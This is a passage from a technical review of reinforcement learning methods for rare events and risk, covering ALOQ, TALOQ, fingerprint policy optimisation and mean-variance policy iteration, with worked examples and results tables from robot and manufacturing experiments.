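Computing time is a second constraint. Updating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of episodes, so ten times as many episodes take a thousand times as long. Doumont and colleagues avoided this by using a linear model, which they ran with more than 20,000 observations.

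ALOQ has no proof of convergence. When it appeared, existing proofs for Bayesian quadrature did not cover methods that actively choose which points to evaluate. *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods* (Kanagawa and Hennig, 2019) gave the first proof for a broad class of these methods, but it covers estimating a single average with a fixed model, whereas ALOQ compares many averages and changes its warping and lengthscales as it runs. *Bayesian Optimization with Expensive Integrands* (Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier, 2018) proved that a rival method converges when θ has finitely many values. Paul and colleagues expect this method to struggle with rare events because it has no warping or re-testing, but they did not include it in their experiments.

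A more practical worry is that the estimate of p(θ) may be poor. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Quadrature Optimization* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case where only a few samples from p(θ) are available. Its method maximises the average under the worst distribution it allows, giving up some expected return to protect against a bad estimate.

Much rarer events need a different model. Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026), in *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, look for designs that fail between once in a million and once in a hundred million times, a level of reliability required of memory chip cells. They model a continuous measure of performance, rather than a cost that jumps at failure, and count a design as failed when the measure crosses a threshold. At a failure rate of one in ten million, estimating the rate to within 10% by plain sampling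 would take about a billion samples, so they add importance sampling. Their method minimises the probability of failure, which is suitable when all failures are equally bad.

### Transferable ALOQ

The hexapod's poor performance outside the simulator led Paul and colleagues to develop Transferable ALOQ (TALOQ) in the 2020 paper. TALOQ gives the Gaussian process an additional input, δ, which is 0 for a simulated trial and 1 for a physical one. The lengthscale for δ measures how well the simulator predicts reality. The more similar the simulated and physical returns are, the longer the lengthscale and the more a simulated trial informs predictions about the physical robot.

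TALOQ picks a policy by its predicted average on the physical robot. To decide where to test it, TALOQ calculates

γ = reduction in uncertainty from a simulated trial / reduction from a physical trial.

It runs the simulator if γ is above a threshold k, and the robot otherwise. The paper's pseudocode has this rule the wrong way round. An engineer would set k low if physical trials are very expensive.

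The main test used a physical arm that had to hit a hanging ball to make it move at 0.75 metres per second. The policy had five parameters, and there was a 5% chance that one joint would be stuck. The maximum reward was 100. ALOQ, trained only in simulation with 200 trials, had a median return of 4.23 on the robot over 20 runs. TALOQ also had 200 trials per run, and its three runs reached expected returns of 28.18, 89.18 and 93.60 after 13, 34 and 48 physical trials.

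This is a large improvement, but three runs with such different results give only a rough idea of how reliable TALOQ is. In the physical test, Paul and colleagues also did not compare TALOQ with ALOQ trained entirely on the robot, so the test does not show how many physical trials the simulator saved. They did make that comparison in simulation, using one simulator in place of reality, and TALOQ learned faster.

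TALOQ also has to control θ on the physical machine. An engineer can imitate a stuck joint by disabling its motor, but cannot produce a gale on demand. *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures under Input Uncertainty* (2025) treats optimisation with an uncontrollable θ as a separate problem that needs its own methods.

### Fingerprint policy optimisation

Fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO) extends the approach to neural networks with thousands of parameters. It updates φ with a policy gradient method, in this case TRPO, and uses Bayesian optimisation only to choose ψ, the parameters of the training distribution q(θ). In the simplest case ψ is a single number, the probability of the rare event.

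OFFER chooses ψ to make the gradient less noisy. FPO chooses the ψ that it predicts will give the best policy after the next update:

ψ = the value that maximises J(φ after one update on a batch drawn from q).

Paul and colleagues learn this relationship from experience. They draw a batch of conditions from q, update the policy, and measure the new policy's average return under p(θ). If θ has a limited number of values, they run the policy under each value and weight the results by the values' true probabilities. They then record the new policy's average return along with ψ and a description of the old policy, and fit the Gaussian process to these records to choose the next ψ.

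The description has to be short, because Bayesian optimisation cannot handle 20,000 policy parameters as inputs. Paul and colleagues call it a fingerprint and propose two versions. The state fingerprint fits a normal distribution to the states the policy visits and adds the number of updates so far. The action fingerprint does the same for the actions the policy takes. A fingerprint only needs to distinguish stages of learning that require different training conditions, so it does not matter that many different policies could share one. The number of updates alone was not enough, because the Gaussian process then treated all the differences in return as noise.

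FPO does not weight its episodes by p/q, so its gradient is biased towards the conditions that q makes common. Suppose a bad wind occurs with probability 0.01. A fast helicopter policy has a cost of 100 in ordinary wind and 2,000 in the bad wind, while a slow policy has costs of 150 and 200. The fast policy has the lower expected cost, 119 against 150.5. If q makes the bad wind occur half the time, the average costs become 1,050 and 175, and the gradient favours the slow policy. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) warns about this effect, in which training on a changed distribution produces policies that are suboptimal under the true one.

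Paul and colleagues accept the bias because a slightly wrong direction with little noise can improve a policy more than a correct but very noisy one. As a safeguard, FPO measures every new policy under p(θ). In the helicopter example, these measurements would show the expected cost rising, and FPO would learn to choose a lower probability of bad wind for similar policies. Paul and colleagues also raise their objection to OFFER's weights here, but it seems too strong for FPO, which draws θ once per episode and so would need only the weight p(θ)/q(θ).

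### The half-cheetah and the ant

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. In 98% of episodes its target speed was 2, and in the other 2% it was 4, with a large bonus. The ant is a simulated walker with a more complicated body. At any speed above 2, it had a 5% risk of damage that reduced its return. The table shows median final returns over ten runs.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
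| FPO, state fingerprint | 5,464 | 674 |
| EPOpt | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| Every θ, weighted by p(θ) | 2,796 | 273 |
| Random event probability for each update | 2,133 | 576 |
| OFFER | 1,097 | not run |
| TRPO with θ drawn from p(θ) | 1,071 | −1,669 |

OFFER did hardly better than plain TRPO on the half-cheetah, because neither accounted for the rare event. OFFER may have failed because a runner that cannot yet reach a speed of 4 never earns the bonus, so the rare episodes do not produce the large gradients that OFFER relies on. Unstable weights are an unlikely explanation, since the event changed the target speed and the reward but not the physics. FPO started with a 50% chance of the rare event and later settled at around 60%.

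The third row is the best evidence for accepting bias. This method ran the policy in every condition and weighted each by its true probability, so it had no bias from q and could not miss the rare event. It still reached only about half of FPO's return on the half-cheetah. FPO apparently helped the half-cheetah learn the higher speed by giving it far more practice than its 2% share. But FPO's result depended on how it chose ψ, and its median fell to 3,187 with a different rule for scoring candidates.

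*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) optimises CVaR, whereas FPO optimises the average. On the half-cheetah, the rare event was a bonus, so Paul and colleagues trained EPOpt on the best episodes instead of the worst. It needed about five times as many samples as FPO.

On the ant, plain TRPO and EPOpt learned to run too fast and never learned that the damage outweighed the gain from speed. FPO avoided this, but so did the simpler approach of fixing the probability of damage throughout training. Paul and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and all five policies eventually performed as well as FPO, though they learned more slowly at first. FPO's choice stayed close to 0.5, so most of the benefit came from making damage frequent in training, and adjusting the frequency mainly sped up learning. The paper reports no fixed-probability test on the half-cheetah, where FPO's lead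 was much larger and a constant 0.6 would have been the obvious comparison.

Keeping the policy gradient may also have a drawback. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) compares PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tests whole sets of policy parameters and keeps the better ones. As the share of events that mattered fell from 100% to 10%, CMA-ES was barely affected, while PPO fell further behind. CMA-ES did not need a simulator that could produce the event on demand. An event with a 10% probability is fairly common by the standards of the half-cheetah test.

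## Penalising variance: mean-variance policy iteration

Unlike OFFER, ALOQ and FPO, which change the training conditions, mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) changes the objective so that a policy with steadier rewards can rank above one with a higher average reward.

### A goal built on single rewards

MVPI measures variance at the level of single time steps. Let r be the reward at a randomly chosen step, where the chance of choosing step t is proportional to γ^t. The mean of r is (1 − γ) times the expected return, so maximising one maximises the other. Zhang and colleagues set the goal as

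J_λ = E[r] − λV(r),

where V is the variance and λ sets how heavily it counts.

Most earlier methods penalised the variance of the whole return. Zhang and colleagues describe three of them, by Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2013), and Xie and colleagues (2018). The 2012 and 2013 methods had worked on small problems in portfolio management and traffic control. The 2012 and 2018 methods use the squared return, R², in their updates, which makes the updates very noisy. In an episode of 1,000 steps that each earn a reward of 5, R² is 25 million, while the squared reward for a single step, r², is 25.

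Bisi and colleagues introduced the per-step variance in 2020. They argued that it captures short-term risk better and usually leads to smoother behaviour, and they proved that it gives an upper bound on the variance of the return. Zhang and colleagues use it mainly because of this bound, in place of the variance of the return, which is harder to reduce.

### Removing the policy from the reward

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so J_λ is the same as the ordinary average of a new reward,

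r − λ(r − m)²,

where m is the current policy's mean per-step reward. The problem is that m changes whenever the policy does, so the same action in the same state earns a different reward after each update. Standard algorithms assume that this does not happen. Bisi and colleagues got around the problem with a purpose-built algorithm, TRVO, which resembles TRPO and needs fresh episodes from the current policy.

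MVPI removes m with an identity:

x² = max over y of (2xy − y²).

It holds because 2xy − y² equals x² − (x − y)², which is largest when y = x. Since V(r) = E[r²] − (E[r])², the only part of J_λ that is not a plain average is (E[r])². Applying the identity to that part gives

J_λ = max over y of { E[r − λr² + 2λry] − λy² }.

Once y is fixed, the expression inside the square brackets is a reward that no longer depends on the policy. MVPI alternates between two steps:

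1. Set y to the current policy's mean per-step reward.
2. Keep y fixed and find the policy with the highest average adjusted reward, r − λr² + 2λry.

The second step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the same states, actions and transitions as before. Any algorithm that maximises average reward can solve it, including those that learn from stored experience. When y changes, such an algorithm only has to recalculate the adjusted reward for each stored step. The older variance methods cannot easily reuse old episodes, because that would require importance weights that multiply across time steps, as OFFER's do.

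For a policy with mean reward m, the expression in curly brackets is λ(m − y)² below J_λ, so keeping y fixed can underestimate a new policy but never overestimate it. The gap is zero for the current policy, so any policy that scores higher than the current one with y fixed also has a higher J_λ. J_λ therefore never falls from one round to the next.

For policies with parameters φ, Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, J_λ converges and its slope with respect to φ comes arbitrarily close to zero. Both results assume that the second step finds the best policy exactly, which is unrealistic for a neural network. They also do not rule out stopping at a local optimum.

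### One decision at two values of λ

Suppose at every step the agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 3 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action has a mean reward of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25. At λ = 1, J_λ is 1 for the safe action and 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75 for the risky one.

If MVPI starts with the risky action, it sets y to 1.5. The average adjusted rewards are then

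risky: 1.5 − 4.5 + 4.5 = 1.5
safe: 1 − 1 + 3 = 3

so MVPI switches to the safe action. In the next round y is 1, the adjusted values are 2 for safe and 0 for risky, and MVPI stops at the right answer.

At λ = 0.24, the safe action is still slightly better, with a J_λ of 1 against 0.96 for the risky action. If MVPI starts from the risky action, y is again 1.5 and the adjusted values are 1.5 for risky and 1.48 for safe, so it stays with the worse action. The safe action's mean is 0.5 below y, so fixing y understates its J_λ by 0.24 × 0.5² = 0.06, which is more than its advantage of 0.04.

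Small changes to the policy would not help either. A policy that chose the safe action 10% of the time would have a J_λ of 0.959, slightly below 0.96. For any λ between 0.2 and 0.25, MVPI ends up with the action it started with. Trying several starting policies solves the problem here, but takes a lot of computation when each policy needs a million steps to train.

### Tests on simulated robots

For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues combined MVPI with TD3, an algorithm for continuous control that learns from stored experience. MVPI-TD3 sets y to the average of the last 10,000 rewards and makes a single TD3 update before adjusting y again. It never solves the second step completely, so the guarantees do not strictly apply.

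They tested it on eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and added a little random noise to every action. They trained each method for a million steps in each of 10 runs, then measured its returns over 100 episodes. Their risk-aware score was the mean return minus λ times the variance of the return, with λ = 1. MVPI-TD3 scored better than plain TD3 on six of the eight tasks. The table shows how its results differed from TD3's.

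| Task | Mean return | Variance of return | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −44% | −98% | +285% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | +130% |
| Walker | −55% | −88% | +30% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +81% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +42% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +32% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% | −1% |

The hopper became much more consistent with almost no loss of return, while the half-cheetah lost nearly half its return. Such a loss barely affects the risk-aware score. If a policy has a mean return of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 500, its variance is 250,000 and its score is −245,000, so halving the mean hardly changes the score. On the half-cheetah, TRVO scored 92% better than TD3 even though its mean return was 87% lower. The last column of the table is a better measure, and by that measure TRVO did 54% worse than TD3.

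The three methods that penalised the variance of the whole return learned almost nothing, except for one on the reacher task. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that per-step variance is easier to optimise. That is plausible, but the per-step methods also used stronger base algorithms, TD3 and PPO, which may account for part of the gap.

None of these tasks was designed to include a rare disaster. The added noise was equally mild in every episode, so the results show that MVPI can make a robot more consistent under constant small disturbances, but they don't show that it would avoid a crash that happens in 1 in 100 episodes. There is a 37% chance that such a crash would never occur in a set of 100 test episodes.

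### How per-step variance relates to the variance of the return

The limit proved by Bisi and colleagues is

V(R) ≤ V(r)/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, the variance of the return can range from zero to 10,000 times the per-step variance. The three reward patterns below all have a per-step variance of about 1 and an average return of about 100.

| Rewards | Variance of the return |
|---|---|
| 0 and 2 alternate in every episode | 0 |
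| A coin toss at each step decides between 0 and 2 | 50 |
| One coin toss decides between 0 and 2 for the whole episode | 10,000 |

MVPI penalises all three equally. The first is completely predictable, so the penalty serves no purpose if only the return matters. The third is like a bad wind that lasts a whole flight and makes every step a little worse, and the penalty is far too weak for that risk.

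Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy with the lowest per-step variance may not have the lowest variance of return. Per-step variance worked well as a substitute in their robot tests, judging by the variances of whole returns in the results table. It can also be the right measure in its own right, for example for an investor who cannot tolerate large daily losses even if gains offset them over the year.

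### When a large reward becomes a penalty

MVPI's adjusted reward, r − λr² + 2λry, where y is the policy's average reward, can heavily penalise good outcomes. It rises with r only up to r = y + 1/(2λ). At λ = 1, a reward more than 0.5 above the average is worth less to the learner than one exactly 0.5 above it.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, show how penalising per-step variance can stop an agent from completing a task. Their agent has to reach the exit of a maze and loses 1 for each ordinary move. A short route crosses a cell with a random reward of −15, −1 or 13, which averages −1. A longer route avoids the cell, so its return has no variance. Raising the exit reward from 10 to 20 makes the longer route no riskier, but increases its per-step variance from 10 to 36.4.

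MVPI found the longer route when the exit paid 20, but not when it paid 40. Luo and colleagues used λ = 0.2, and an untrained agent that wanders until the 100-move limit has a y of about −0.095. An exit reward of 20 therefore becomes

20 − 0.2 × 20² + 2 × 0.2 × 20 × (−0.095) ≈ −61,

and each ordinary move costs 1.16. Taking the longer route to the exit costs about 72 in total, while wandering costs about 111, so the agent still heads for the exit. With an exit reward of 40, the adjusted value is about −282, and wandering is cheaper.

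The objective itself is at fault, because at λ = 0.2 wandering has a higher J_λ than reaching the exit. By the same arithmetic, a λ below about 0.08 would make the exit worthwhile again, but Luo and colleagues tried only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 when tuning. Their tests may therefore make MVPI look worse than it would with more careful tuning. Even so, an engineer who doubles a perfectly safe reward should not have to retune the penalty for risk. Scaling down all the rewards does not avoid the problem, because dividing them by 10 divides the mean by 10 and the variance by 100, which has the same effect as dividing λ by 10.

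In another test, a simulated spacecraft earned 100 for landing, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 90 if it landed on the right. MVPI never learned to land, because the adjustment turned the landing reward negative. In all three MuJoCo tasks where one region had noisy rewards, MVPI learned to avoid that region. When the noise instead faded as the robot moved forward, MVPI failed to learn to move away from the noise.

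### Gini deviation and other measures of spread

Luo and colleagues propose replacing variance with Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent episodes:

GD = ½ E|R₁ − R₂|.

Squaring the difference instead of taking its absolute value would give the variance. With the absolute value, doubling every reward doubles the penalty instead of quadrupling it, and a single extreme episode disturbs the gradient less. In the landing test, their method earned about as much as plain REINFORCE and landed on the left more often. However, it needs a batch of complete episodes for each round of updates (50 in the maze), whereas MVPI-TD3 can update after every step.

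But the square also makes variance sensitive to rare disasters. The fast and steady policies described earlier both usually cost 100. The fast one costs 2,000 in 1% of episodes, and the steady one costs 600 in 5%.

| | Fast | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 119 | 125 |
| Variance | 35,739 | 11,875 |
| Gini deviation | 18.8 | 23.8 |

The fast policy has both the lower expected cost and the lower Gini deviation, so no λ would make the Gini method select the steady one. Someone worried mainly about the loss of 2,000 would do better to penalise variance here, provided the learner can estimate it.

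Variance is often hard to estimate. In *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared nine measures of spread on a maze, the landing task and two MuJoCo robots. Variance produced unstable updates and often failed to yield a reasonable policy. Semi-variance, which counts only returns below the mean, had the same problems, so the instability does not come from penalising good outcomes. The researchers attribute it to the squared return in the gradient.

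The most consistent measures were Gini deviation and CVaR deviation, which is the mean return minus the average of a chosen worst fraction of returns. Semi-standard deviation, the square root of semi-variance, also did well on most tasks. CVaR deviation and semi-standard deviation focus on bad outcomes, so a learner can stay stable without treating every unexpectedly good outcome as a risk. All nine measures applied to the whole return, so the comparison does not test MVPI, which squares only single rewards.

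### The case for variance in 2026

Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, still favour variance for manufacturing. They argue that engineers want a single, interpretable risk setting, and that variance corresponds directly to what engineers already call process variability. CVaR measures the worst outcomes, whereas a manufacturer may care about the consistency of everything it makes.

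Whiteson and his co-authors penalise the variance of the return without training a second neural network to estimate it. Their preferred version measures risk by the fluctuations in the learner's own value estimates. They prove that learning converges as long as this penalty stays within a fixed limit, even if it is a poor estimate of the true variance. The proof therefore shows that learning is stable, but not that the final policy has the lowest risk for its return.

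In a case study on the production of superconducting wire, the agent adjusted the current and voltage of a heater to keep the wire's maximum current high. The simulator was built from 58,240 factory measurements, with added noise that grew near the limits of the heater's settings. The best penalty cut the standard deviation of the return by 63% and lowered the wire's mean current by 6.3%. The average of the worst 10% of returns rose from 50.77 to 52.55, so reducing the spread also improved the bad outcomes in this case. The policy has not run on the production line.

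A penalty 100 times stronger made returns less consistent again, raising their standard deviation from 2.52 to 4.16. Panda and colleagues attribute this to a policy that hardly changed its actions, which kept per-step variance low but let total returns differ widely between episodes. An engineer using MVPI should therefore check the spread of total returns at several values of λ.
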